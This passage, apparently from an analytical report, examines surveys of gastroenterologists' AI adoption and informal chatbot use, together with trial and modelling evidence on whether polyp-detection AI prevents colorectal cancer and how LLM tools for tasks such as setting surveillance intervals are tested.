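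Crespo and colleagues give adoption rates of 50% to 60% for Germany and the United States. But the American survey they cite, *Physician perceptions on the current and future impact of artificial intelligence* (Leggett, Parasa and colleagues, 2024), found that 6.7% of respondents used AI in practice.

More recent American figures are much higher. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members between November 2025 and January 2026. TechTarget's *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians* reports that 61% of the gastroenterologists among them used AI, a rate second only to that of neurologists. Across all specialties, doctors used AI most often to search the literature (35%) and to dictate or record notes (29%). Use has clearly grown since Leggett's respondents answered in 2020, but the two surveys can't show by how much, because they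 reached different people and Doximity's members had already joined a digital platform.

*Perception and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Among Gastroenterology Fellows* (Tariq, Dilmaghani and colleagues, 2025) also reports a figure of 6.7%, among 193 American trainees and early-career specialists. The same abstract puts AI use at 65.4% among trainees and 82.0% among early-career specialists. These figures can't all answer the same question, so the survey is of little help in estimating use.

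Kral and colleagues surveyed 966 gastroenterologists from 34 European countries between June and August 2025, asking only about LLMs, and found that 55.3% used them. Among the users, 54.4% did so weekly and 20.2% daily, and 58.2% used them to support clinical decisions, which is roughly a third of all respondents. Only 7.8% had formal training.

Most users (81.0%) rated LLMs as moderately or highly reliable, although 42.7% reported inaccuracies. Those who reported inaccuracies trusted the tools less. The other users may have received accurate answers or may have missed the errors.

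Survey results can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the choice of country. In *Healthcare Providers' Perspectives on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Devi, Colbert and colleagues (2026) surveyed 323 professionals who treat inflammatory bowel disease, a group of long-term conditions in which the gut becomes inflamed. They found that 40.6% had adopted AI-assisted endoscopy, but only 21.4% used AI in caring for these patients or in research on the disease.

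| Survey | Dates | Replies | What counted as use | Share using | Possible range given non-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leggett and colleagues | May–July 2020 | 374 of 10,162 | AI in clinical practice | 6.7% | under 1% to 97% |
| Maida and colleagues | May–June 2024 | 150 of 320 | AI in endoscopy | 49.3% | 23% to 76% |
| Devi and colleagues | January–May 2025 | 323, open invitation | AI-assisted endoscopy | 40.6% | unknown |
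| Crespo and colleagues | February–April 2025 | 283 of 2,857 | Any AI | 60.2% | 6% to 96% |
| Kral and colleagues | June–August 2025 | 966, open invitation | LLMs | 55.3% | unknown |

The last column uses the same calculation as the Spanish example. The calculation can't be done for the two surveys with open invitations, because the researchers recruited partly through social media and nobody knows how many people saw the link. Of the 13 surveys that Soleymanjahi and colleagues reviewed, seven have no known response rate, and the rates for the other six range from 3.7% to 92%. One Chinese survey left out doctors who had never used AI.

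Self-reports also show little about how often a doctor uses a tool. In one of the American studies in that review, endoscopists who could choose whether to use CADe turned it on in 542 of 1,041 colonoscopies. A doctor who used it in half of procedures and one who used it in every procedure would both count as users in a survey.

### Too many rules or too few

The European respondents most often named institutional regulations as a barrier to using LLMs (45.7%), ahead of cost (36.1%). In Spain, 46% of respondents complained that institutions had no strategy. The European respondents seemed to want fewer rules, while the Spanish respondents seemed to want more.

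The two groups' answers differ partly because they had different tools in mind. Kral and colleagues asked about LLMs, which hospitals have good reason to restrict because doctors may type patient data into them. The Spanish question covered every kind of AI, including equipment that a hospital without a strategy may never buy. The surveys also offered different answer options. The Spanish list of barriers included a lack of institutional strategy but not restrictive rules, so a doctor whose hospital had blocked ChatGPT could not report it.

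Both complaints, that AI use is restricted and that there is no strategy for it, can apply to the same hospital. If a hospital forbids public chatbots and offers no alternative, some of its doctors will probably use them on their phones.

In a June 2025 survey by the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors in the United Kingdom, 36% of respondents named too little regulation as a barrier to clinical AI, while 18% named too much. The question was about regulation in the NHS rather than the rules of a particular hospital, but the result suggests that most doctors who use AI informally are not opposed to oversight.

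Many doctors' employers have taken no position on generative AI. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs). A quarter had used generative AI in clinical practice, and most of those had used ChatGPT. Only 11% said their employer had encouraged its use, 3% said their employer had prohibited it, and at least three-quarters reported neither. Some of these answers are hard to interpret because 44% of the GPs were partners, who run their practices and are in effect their own employers.

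GPs who reported a ban on generative AI were more likely to have used it than those who reported no ban. This is weak evidence on whether bans work, because only 35 GPs reported one, users have more reason to find out about a ban, and some may have stopped using AI when the ban began.

Training figures vary widely because researchers count different things. In Blease's survey, 5% of GPs had received training in generative AI from their employer. Among the hospital doctors who responded to the Royal College of Physicians, 6% had access to training in AI tools, 66% did not and the rest didn't know. Spain's 18.4% covers formal training from any source. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 73% of American doctors had received at least some training, most often from their employer, but only 11% of those with any training had received a lot of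 it. A short introduction to note-taking software would count towards the 73%, but it wouldn't prepare a gastroenterologist to judge a chatbot's advice on a liver patient.

### Surveys that asked who supplied the tool

None of the gastroenterology surveys above reports who supplied the tools. The clearest data on this for any group of doctors come from British general practice. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025), written with the GPs' professional college, reports that 28% of the 2,108 GPs surveyed used AI in clinical practice. Of all respondents, 13% used tools provided by their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves and 4% used both.

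Just over half of the GPs who used AI had brought in at least one tool of their own, and about six in ten used at least one that their practice had provided. If Spanish gastroenterologists resembled these GPs, "mostly outside institutional frameworks" would overstate how often they supply their own tools. The phrase could still be accurate if a framework must include a policy or training, because a practice can provide a tool without either. In focus groups, GPs said some regional NHS bodies forbade all AI use and others encouraged pilots.

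Younger GPs were more likely to find their own AI tools (15% of those under 35, against 8% of those aged 55 or over). GPs in deprived areas were less likely to use AI, especially tools their practice supplied. If nobody ensures that practices supply these tools, poorer patients may therefore get less of whatever protection institutional tools offer.

In a Royal College of Physicians survey of hospital doctors, 69% of respondents said they used personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions, and 21% used a personal AI scribe. But only 305 people answered that question, while 571 answered the general one about how often they used AI. If those who skipped the question didn't use personal chatbots, the share who did falls to about 37%. The survey shows that at least 200 or so hospital doctors were putting clinical questions to personal chatbots, but with so few responses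 from the 18,808 doctors invited, it can't establish how common this is.

In the same survey, 317 people answered another question about which clinical tasks AI supported in their organisation. Of these, 42% named interpreting scans or laboratory samples, 29% scribes and 19% decision support. This fits the likely pattern in gastroenterology, where the hospital supplies the software that analyses images and doctors find their own chatbots.

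Hospitals might adopt AI scribes, or individual staff might start using them on their own. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, the month of the survey, a senior NHS England official told both hospitals and individual staff to stop adopting non-compliant scribes.

The strongest evidence of AI use without institutional backing comes from a single US hospital. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed all 70 clinicians who provided general inpatient care at a large academic centre that had not endorsed any AI tool for this work. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical practice, and 28 of those used OpenEvidence, the chatbot for physicians. Nearly all the users turned to AI for possible diagnoses and for help choosing tests or treatments, though most did so in fewer than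 a quarter of cases.

The response rate was 77%, so the true share of AI users in that group must lie between 51%, if none of the non-respondents used AI, and 74%, if all of them did. This range is far more informative than the Spanish one, but it applies to one hospital and to general inpatient care rather than gastroenterology. Seven of the 18 non-users gave the lack of hospital endorsement or availability as a reason, so an approved tool might have attracted some of them as well as existing users.

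In a December 2025 survey of 518 people working in American healthcare, Wolters Kluwer (2026) found that 40% had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work, nearly 20% had used one, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Half of respondents cited the need for faster workflows as a reason. The company sells clinical information and AI products to hospitals, so it benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved competitors. Half of the sample were administrators, and people may be reluctant to admit to breaking a rule, so the figures for doctors could be higher or lower.

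The American Medical Association's survey from January and February 2026 is larger and more recent than most of these, but it doesn't separate approved from unapproved use. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the share of doctors who use AI in their practices as 81%. In the full report, this figure includes 72% who named at least one use and 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. Only the 72% should count as users. The association did not verify what organisations had deployed, so some of these doctors may have been using tools their employer had not installed.

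The survey of American doctors asked only one question about the source of tools, and it concerned privacy. It found that 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for institutional tools. In the Nuffield Trust survey of British GPs, by contrast, 69% of AI users worried about privacy and data security whether the practice had provided the tool or they had found it themselves. American doctors evidently see outside tools as riskier, but that alone won't keep them using approved tools if those are slow or unavailable.

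### Whether doctors know the rules

Doctors can report unauthorised use accurately only if they know what their hospital has authorised. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 29% of clinical staff were aware of their organisation's main AI policies, compared with 17% of administrators, even though administrators were three times as likely to help write the policies.

Clinicians who know that a policy exists may not know much about what it covers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 51% of the clinicians who were aware of policies knew of one listing approved and unapproved tools. Only 35% knew of guidelines for checking the accuracy of AI output, and 22% said their organisation had set out which responsibilities belong to the clinician and which to the tool.

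Trainees may know even less about AI policy. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 94% of respondents were unaware or unsure of the policy at the health system where they practised. Only 49 of 347 eligible trainees replied, and most of them were still medical students, so the figure is weak evidence about qualified gastroenterologists.

Because of this ignorance, some doctors will report in surveys that their hospital has no policy when it has one they have never seen. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a survey of nurses, handles this by counting "do not know" as a separate answer to whether the workplace has a policy on AI in patient care. A survey of gastroenterologists could do the same, and also ask whether the hospital supplied, approved or did not know about each tool.

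## Whether polyp-detection AI has been shown to help patients

Hospitals usually provide CADe, and researchers have tested it more than any other AI tool in gastroenterology. The trials leave little doubt that it helps endoscopists find more adenomas. Researchers don't yet know whether it prevents cancers, and the main trial designed to find out won't have ten-year results until the 2030s.

### What the pooled trials found

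All three guideline panels relied on a 2024 analysis that pooled 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. According to ESGE, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with CADe and 36.7% without it. *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 10 percentage points for the gain, which is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

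In some trials, each patient had two colonoscopies in a row, and an adenoma counted as missed if only the second one found it. The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that the miss rate in these trials was 35.3% without CADe and 16.1% with it. This is fairly direct evidence that the software helps doctors find adenomas they would otherwise miss.

The software also led endoscopists to polyps with no real potential to become cancer. They found at least one in 34.0% of colonoscopies with CADe and 28.8% without. Withdrawal, when the endoscopist slowly pulls the tube back while inspecting the bowel, took about half a minute longer with CADe. Bleeding and perforation were no more common.

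The doctors in nearly all these trials knew when the software was on, which may have made them search harder. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, reviewed 43 CADe studies for NICE and noted that all the trials among them were unblinded. However, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* lists a double-blind Chinese trial from 2020 with 962 patients, in which the ADR was 34% with CADe and 28% without. The gain persisted under blinding, though it was a little smaller than in the pooled trials.

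A hospital buys a particular product, so an average across all products is of limited use to it. Downes and colleagues therefore analysed eight systems separately. The ADR rose with every system, though for two (Argus and Discovery) the result was also compatible with no effect. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a newer analysis of 48 trials and 38,986 patients, found relative increases in ADR of 26% for ENDO-AID, 18% for CAD EYE and 15% for GI Genius. The margins of error overlap, so these figures don't establish which product is best.

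### Why more adenomas may not mean many fewer cancers

Researchers use the ADR as a stand-in for cancer prevention because trials can measure it within days, whereas cancers take years to appear. The ADR is a valid stand-in only if enough of the extra adenomas CADe finds would otherwise have become dangerous.

The clearest evidence comes from an Italian trial that Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*. It enrolled people whose stool test had found traces of blood, a group in which adenomas are common. The main outcome was the detection of advanced adenomas, which are at least 10 mm across or have a cell structure that signals a higher risk of cancer.

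GI Genius raised the adenoma detection rate from 59.8% to 67.6%. But doctors found advanced adenomas in 21.3% of patients with the software and 20.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer, in 91 patients in each group.

The counts of individual adenomas show where the gain came from. The two groups were almost the same size (506 and 503 patients), so a simple subtraction is fair:

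- all adenomas: 922 with CADe − 675 without = 247 more
- adenomas under 5 mm: 675 with CADe − 437 without = 238 more

About 96% of the extra adenomas were under 5 mm. Some tiny adenomas grow, and removing one early may spare a patient a larger problem later, but most never become cancer.

A Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people found a similar pattern. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found that the adenoma detection rate rose significantly only among people with a positive stool test. Tiny adenomas accounted for the increase, and finding them would mean an earlier repeat colonoscopy under American follow-up rules.

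The pooled trials are slightly more encouraging. Endoscopists found at least one advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion in 12.7% of patients with CADe and 11.5% without. But ecancer's *AI-assisted colonoscopy increases polyp and adenoma detection in routine screening* reports that the number of these growths found per colonoscopy was no higher with CADe. If CADe does find more dangerous growths, the gain is much smaller than the eight-point rise in the ADR.

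The analysis of 48 trials found that ENDO-AID and GI Genius may help doctors find more serrated lesions, but Downes and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for any of the eight products.

### The simulation behind the guidelines

No trial had counted cancers, so the panels needed another way to estimate them. *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) used a computer model to follow 100,000 simulated people aged 60 to 69 for ten years after a screening colonoscopy, with and without CADe.

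| Over ten years, per 10,000 people | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer |
| Cancers that appear after the colonoscopy | 34 | 23 | 11 fewer |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer |
| People who have surveillance colonoscopies | about 2,645 | about 3,280 | 635 more |

One sentence in ESGE's statement swaps the two death figures, which would mean more deaths with CADe. This is an error, because the same sentence reports two fewer deaths and ESGE's table matches the figures above.

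The whole reduction comes from cancers that appear after the colonoscopy, which fall by about a third. The number of other cancers is 48 per 10,000 in both columns, presumably because these cancers were already present at the time of the colonoscopy.

Surveillance colonoscopies are the follow-up examinations that doctors schedule after removing adenomas. The trade-off is easier to judge as ratios:

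- 10,000 ÷ 11 ≈ 909 people must have a colonoscopy with CADe to avoid one cancer
- 635 ÷ 11 ≈ 58 more people enter surveillance for each cancer avoided
- 635 ÷ 2 ≈ 318 more people enter surveillance for each death avoided

Even these ratios look more precise than they are. The 95% confidence interval for cancers runs from 43 fewer per 10,000 to 21 more. This includes zero, so CADe may not prevent any cancers, though nobody thinks it causes them. At the favourable end of the interval, only about 15 people would enter surveillance for each cancer avoided. The increase in surveillance is far more certain, with an interval of roughly 580 to 690 per 10,000.

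Hassan and colleagues also modelled people who take a stool test every two years and have a colonoscopy only if it is positive. In that group, CADe prevented about five cancers per 10,000 people and put about 82 more under surveillance, or about 16 for each cancer prevented. Both effects are small because more than half of these patients need surveillance anyway. The ratio of 58 therefore applies where colonoscopy is the first screening test, as it often is in the United States and Germany, whereas many European countries start with a stool test.

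The model can't show whether the extra adenomas matter, because the modellers assumed how much finding them reduces cancer. They took the link between a doctor's ADR and later cancers from the Polish study of 789 doctors, all of whom worked without AI. If finding adenomas with CADe protects patients less than finding them through better technique, as NICE's clinical experts thought possible, the true benefit is smaller than 11 cancers. Sultan told GI & Hepatology News that the model "included a lot of assumptions", which lowered the AGA panel's certainty.

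The model may also understate the benefit. An adenoma takes about ten years on average to become cancer, so a model that stops at ten years leaves out many of the cancers that removing small adenomas might prevent. Models with a longer horizon give more favorable results for AI. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention* describes an earlier simulation of Americans who could have a colonoscopy every ten years from age 50 to 80, with follow-up to age 100. In the simulation, ordinary colonoscopy cut cancers by 44.2% compared with no screening, and colonoscopy with AI cut them by 48.9%. AI also saved $57 per person.

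*Beyond diagnostic accuracy* summarises a 2025 Spanish model, which estimated that AI would prevent seven cancers per 1,000 patients over their lifetimes, more than six times the rate in the ten-year model. But the Spanish model assumed that doctors would also use CADx to leave some harmless polyps in place and discard others without laboratory analysis, which few health services allow yet. Both longer models still depend on the extra adenomas being worth finding.

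### Three panels, three recommendations

The BMJ panel weakly recommends against routine CADe, ESGE weakly recommends it, and AGA makes no recommendation. Differences in evidence explain very little of this split. The BMJ team gave ESGE its evidence tables, and AGA used the same simulation results. Sultan, Dennis Shung and Farid Foroutan signed the BMJ guideline and also appear in SciTechDaily's author list for the AGA guideline.

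The panels also used the same method, GRADE, in which members first rate how certain the evidence is and then weigh benefits against harms. They disagreed at the second step. The two texts that ESGE's members voted on show this clearly. They described the same burdens and uncertain benefits but differed mainly in which they gave more weight.

ESGE let only panel members without financial ties to CADe products vote, so commercial interests don't obviously explain the result. Three of the 23 members were ineligible, and a fourth didn't vote.

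In the simulation, CADe gives a person about a 1 in 909 chance of avoiding cancer over ten years and about a 1 in 16 chance of entering surveillance because of the software. A person could sensibly accept or refuse that, depending on how much they fear cancer and how much they mind colonoscopies and the bowel preparation. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* describes the BMJ panel's review of patients' values, which supports both choices. Patients value a lower risk of death, but they worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and more frequent examinations.

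AGA's panel nearly sided with ESGE. It first proposed a conditional recommendation in favour of CADe but withdrew it after public comment, according to Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance* (2025). The panel ultimately gave cancer and death outcomes priority over the higher ADR.

AGA also considered costs and access to colonoscopy, while the BMJ panel considered only the individual patient and left the health system's perspective for a later update. This can change the answer, because a patient may lose little by having one more colonoscopy, but where there is a waiting list, it takes an appointment that someone with symptoms could have used.

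GRADE allows a weak recommendation when the balance is this close, and both the BMJ panel and ESGE made one. AGA preferred to make no recommendation for or against until it had better data.

Much of the burden behind the BMJ panel's decision comes from rules that medical societies can change. Follow-up guidelines count adenomas, including tiny ones, so patients with more adenomas return sooner. AGA wants societies to reassess follow-up intervals as CADe raises detection. If societies stopped calling people back early for a few tiny adenomas, the figure of 635 would fall without any change to the software, and the case for CADe would improve. How much it improved would depend on whether some cancers were missed because of the longer intervals.

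### Results outside ideal trials

The best evidence from routine care comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which installed CADe devices at randomly selected sites between October 2022 and February 2023. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares 42 sites that received the devices with 97 that did not, using records of about 334,000 colonoscopies.

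At the CADe sites the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At the control sites it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. Subtracting one change from the other gives a net gain of about 4.9 percentage points:

(54.9 − 50.7) − (51.1 − 51.8) = 4.2 + 0.7 = 4.9

The control sites make the study much stronger than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, because anything that affected all veterans' hospitals at the time would show up in both groups. The study measured the effect of making CADe available, whether or not doctors switched it on for a given patient. That estimate is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the equipment, but it probably understates the effect of using it.

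CADe increased the detection of adenomas but had no clear effect on the detection of other lesions. Dominitz and colleagues say its effects on cancer and on doctors' unaided skill remain undetermined. The sites also started with a high ADR. In the Polish study, when doctors who already had an ADR of at least 26% improved it, their patients had no clear reduction in cancer. Veterans are mostly older men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the sites' ADR isn't directly comparable with the Polish figure. Even so, an increase from 51% to 55% may not prevent as many cancers as an increase from 20% to 24%.

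The COLO-DETECT trial tested GI Genius at 12 NHS hospitals in England, in 2,032 patients who came for screening, because of symptoms or for follow-up. Seager, Sharp and colleagues, in *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius artificial intelligence endoscopy*, chose the average number of adenomas per procedure as the main outcome, which avoids the "one and done" problem with the ADR. The average was 1.56 with CADe and 1.21 without, an increase of about 30% after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a larger effect in Denmark, where the ADR rose by 12.5 percentage points, but they allocated patients only partly at random.

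Other trials found little or no benefit. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial of the EndoMind system, reported an ADR of 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without it. The ten participating doctors had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) notes that the doctors working without AI did better than the researchers had expected, which made a small benefit harder to detect.

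AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports a trial in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. Specialists at nine expert centres found adenomas in 34% of patients when they used Fujifilm's AI system, CAD EYE, and in 31% when they didn't. They inspected the bowel for about 15 minutes on average, roughly twice as long as the German doctors. Robert Hüneburg, the trial's first author, thinks current systems may add only a little when examinations are already this careful.

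Two more trials add to the doubt because neither found a difference in ADR. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* covered seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. The other, a screening trial with 1,373 patients in its main analysis, appears in a conference collection misleadingly titled *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*. Both trials found more sessile serrated lesions with CADe, and in the screening trial the share of patients with at least one rose from 6.0% to 9.0%.

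A trial that finds no significant difference can still be compatible with a useful effect, so the table gives the range of gains and losses consistent with each result. Spada and colleagues published their interval, and the others are estimated from the reported percentages.

| Trial | Patients | ADR with CADe | ADR without | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spada and colleagues | 1,009 | 67.6% | 59.8% | 7.8 (1.6 to 13.9) |
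| German private practices | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |
| Lynch syndrome centres | 733 | 34% | 31% | 3 (−4 to 10) |
| Seven hospitals, Europe and Canada | 497 | 38.4% | 37.7% | 0.7 (−8 to 9) |
| Screening trial in the conference collection | 1,373 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 0.8 (−4.5 to 6.1) |

All four null results are compatible with the five-point gain in the veterans' hospitals, but two of them, the German trial and the large screening trial, are hard to reconcile with the eight-point gain in the pooled analysis. A hospital that installs CADe should probably expect a gain closer to five points than eight, and possibly less if its endoscopists are very experienced. Observational studies do little to narrow this estimate. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* found a gain at one centre but notes that several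 others found none.

The evidence is mixed on whether CADe helps weaker endoscopists most. In the analysis of 44 trials, doctors with a low ADR benefited more. But in the veterans' hospitals the gain didn't depend on the doctor's starting ADR, and Downes and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about experience. A hospital therefore has no good basis for reserving the software for its weakest endoscopists or exempting its best ones.

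### Whether CADx can reduce the burden

CADx could in principle offset some of the extra work that CADe creates. If the software could reliably identify harmless polyps, doctors could leave them in place, avoiding both the removal and the laboratory analysis. The Spanish simulation's good result comes partly from this reduction in work, estimated at 173 fewer polyp removals and 370 fewer laboratory analyses per 1,000 patients.

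There is much less evidence for CADx than for CADe. Downes and colleagues found nine studies in which doctors used CADx during live colonoscopies. These covered three systems, and the largest study included 630 polyps. In some studies, CADx helped doctors recognise which polyps could become cancer. In others, it made no clear difference or made them worse at this, and some studies did not compare CADx with the doctor's own judgement.

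Several studies also made the task easier than it is in practice by leaving out polyps the doctor was unsure about, which are the ones where a second opinion would be most useful. They also often classed sessile serrated lesions as harmless, so a system that advised leaving one in place would be scored as correct, even though these lesions can turn into cancer.

The Lynch syndrome trial compared CADx with experts. The software recognised 86% of the polyps that could become cancer, and the experts recognised 90%. Both did worse when the researchers counted serrated lesions as dangerous. These results don't support leaving polyps in place on the software's advice, but they come from expert centres and may not apply to an ordinary clinic, where the doctor's own judgement could be less accurate.

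### A claim that AI has halved later cancers

In May 2026, researchers presented an analysis of American health records that seemed to supply the missing evidence. HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) reports that they compared more than 1.5 million patients who had a colonoscopy in 2015–2019 with as many similar patients from 2022–2025. In the earlier group, 0.21% developed colorectal cancer six to 36 months after the colonoscopy (interval CRC), compared with 0.11% in the later group. The researchers concluded that AI use was associated with "nearly 50% lower interval CRC".

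The study can't support that conclusion, because it compared two periods rather than patients with and without AI. Many patients in the later group will have had a colonoscopy without AI. Matching made the groups similar in age and health, but it couldn't account for other changes between the periods, such as better cameras, higher ADR targets and pandemic disruption.

The adenoma figures are another reason for caution. The recorded ADR was 1.8% in the earlier period and 3.6% in the later one, whereas endoscopists in the pooled trials found adenomas in 36.7% of patients without AI. The records evidently missed the great majority of adenomas, so the apparent doubling could mean only that clinics got better at recording them.

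Another problem is that someone examined in late 2025 had only a few months of follow-up by the time of the presentation, so there was less time for a cancer to appear in the records. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the later group would seem healthier even if nothing had changed.

The effect is also implausibly fast. The difference of 0.10 percentage points is 10 fewer cancers per 10,000 people within three years, almost as many as was projected in the simulation over ten years with CADe in every colonoscopy. Small adenomas grow too slowly for their removal to prevent so many cancers so soon. Finding more large, advanced growths could prevent cancers sooner, but there is little evidence from the trials that CADe finds many more of them.

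A better study of existing records would identify which examinations used CADe and compare patients from the same years. The veterans' hospitals are well suited to this because the sites that received the devices first were chosen at random, and the researchers could follow both groups for later cancers.

### Trials that will count cancers

One large trial, ACCEPT, is designed to test directly whether polyp-detection AI helps patients. It began in Poland in late 2021 and has since spread to Spain, Italy, Denmark, Sweden and Japan. University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes* gives a target of about 220,000 participants, of whom 10,000 had joined by April 2024. The registry entry in OmicsDI's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention* lists new colorectal cancer cases and colorectal cancer deaths after ten years as main outcomes, alongside the usual detection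 rates.

Clínic Barcelona's *Artificial intelligence in Colonoscopy for canCEr PrevenTion (ACCEPT)* describes a trial within national screening programmes that randomly assigns the days on which a clinic uses CADe. This is simpler than randomising each patient, and the researchers can find later cancers through national registries. One weakness is that the same doctors work with and without the software, so if regular use changes how they search unaided, the comparison days will no longer represent ordinary colonoscopy.

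The simulation helps to explain why the trial has to be so large. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two risks, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With the simulated cancer risks of 0.82% and 0.71%, n is about 98,000, for a total of nearly 200,000 people, which is close to ACCEPT's target. With the simulated risks of death, 0.15% and 0.13%, the total would be about 1.1 million. ACCEPT could therefore detect the simulated reduction in cancers but would probably miss the simulated reduction in deaths.

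Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg (2026), in *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality*, followed 84,583 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden for 13 years after offering a third of them a screening colonoscopy. The offer reduced new cancers. HMP Global's *13 year trial finds colonoscopy lowers colorectal cancer incidence* reports that deaths from colorectal cancer were 0.41% in the invited group and 0.47% in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a trial of that size couldn't show that offering colonoscopy reduces deaths, so the additional effect of CADe will be even harder to detect.

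The first ACCEPT participants will reach ten years of follow-up in late 2031, and those who join now will reach it in 2036. By then hospitals will be using later versions of the software, which may be better at finding flat and serrated lesions. A disappointing result might not apply to those versions. If the result is good, each hospital would still need to check that its current product finds at least as many lesions as the one in the trial.

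## How chatbots, decision support and AI note-taking are tested

Researchers can test CADe by counting adenomas, but LLM-based tools have no equally simple measure. A doctor can ask a chatbot anything, in any words, and may get a different answer to the same question the next day. Two good notes of the same consultation can differ in nearly every sentence. The supplier can also replace the model behind a product without the hospital doing anything, and published results then describe software that is no longer in use.

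Older decision support is easier to test. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, for example, adds up points for blood results, blood pressure and other findings in a patient with upper gut bleeding. The same findings always give the same score, so an old validation study still applies as long as the formula hasn't changed. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients*, Rajabnia, Davoodi and colleagues (2026) compared five LLMs with scores of this kind, using the records of 384 patients. Such a comparison needs repeating whenever one of the models changes.

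Published accuracies for LLMs in digestive diseases range from 6.4% to 91.4%, according to *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, a study of advice on hepatitis C. Some of that spread comes from the models and some from the tests. Bustamante-Balén (2025), in *Between hype and hard evidence*, points out that the wording of the question and the layout of the patient's information can change the answer.

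### Tests on written questions

The simplest way to test a chatbot is to ask it a list of questions. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, GPT-4o and three senior gastroenterologists answered 30 common questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Five other gastroenterologists, who didn't know who had written the answers, rated the two sets about equally accurate and the chatbot's slightly more complete (4.42 against 4.19 out of 5).

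This is good evidence that the model could explain the disease, but weaker evidence about treatment decisions. Ready-made questions don't test whether the model can work out which facts in a long record matter, which a doctor with a real patient has to do first.

Doctors need answers that are comprehensive and safe as well as accurate. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* describes LiVersa, an LLM system that looks up liver disease documents before it answers. Hepatologists judged its answers more accurate than those of some general chatbots, but less comprehensive and less safe.

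### Follow-up intervals after polyp removal

Setting the date of the next colonoscopy is a good task for testing AI tools because guidelines give a correct answer. The doctor takes the number and size of the polyps from the colonoscopy report and their type from the laboratory report, then looks up the interval in the guidelines.

Early results were poor. Bustamante-Balén discusses a study of 549 American patients in which GPT-3.5 chose the correct interval for 60.4% and Google's Bard for 50.0%. Both models were out of date by the time the study appeared.

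In *Use of Large Language Models to Determine the Surveillance Colonoscopy Interval*, Acharya, Mehta and colleagues got much better results from GPT-4o. They gave it the conclusions of 1,000 real colonoscopy and laboratory reports and a prompt containing the American guideline. Because an LLM's answers can vary, they ran the test ten times. Average accuracy was 94.6%, but it fell to 88.2% for patients with four or more polyps, who tend to be at higher risk. The improvement over GPT-3.5 can't all be credited to the newer model, because the patients and prompts also differed.

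*Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology* (Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues, 2026) describes a British team's system that used an LLM only to extract findings from the colonoscopy and histopathology reports. A separate program then applied the British guideline as fixed rules. Anyone can inspect the extracted findings, and programmers can edit the rules without changing the model when the guideline changes. The system gave the same output in each of five runs.

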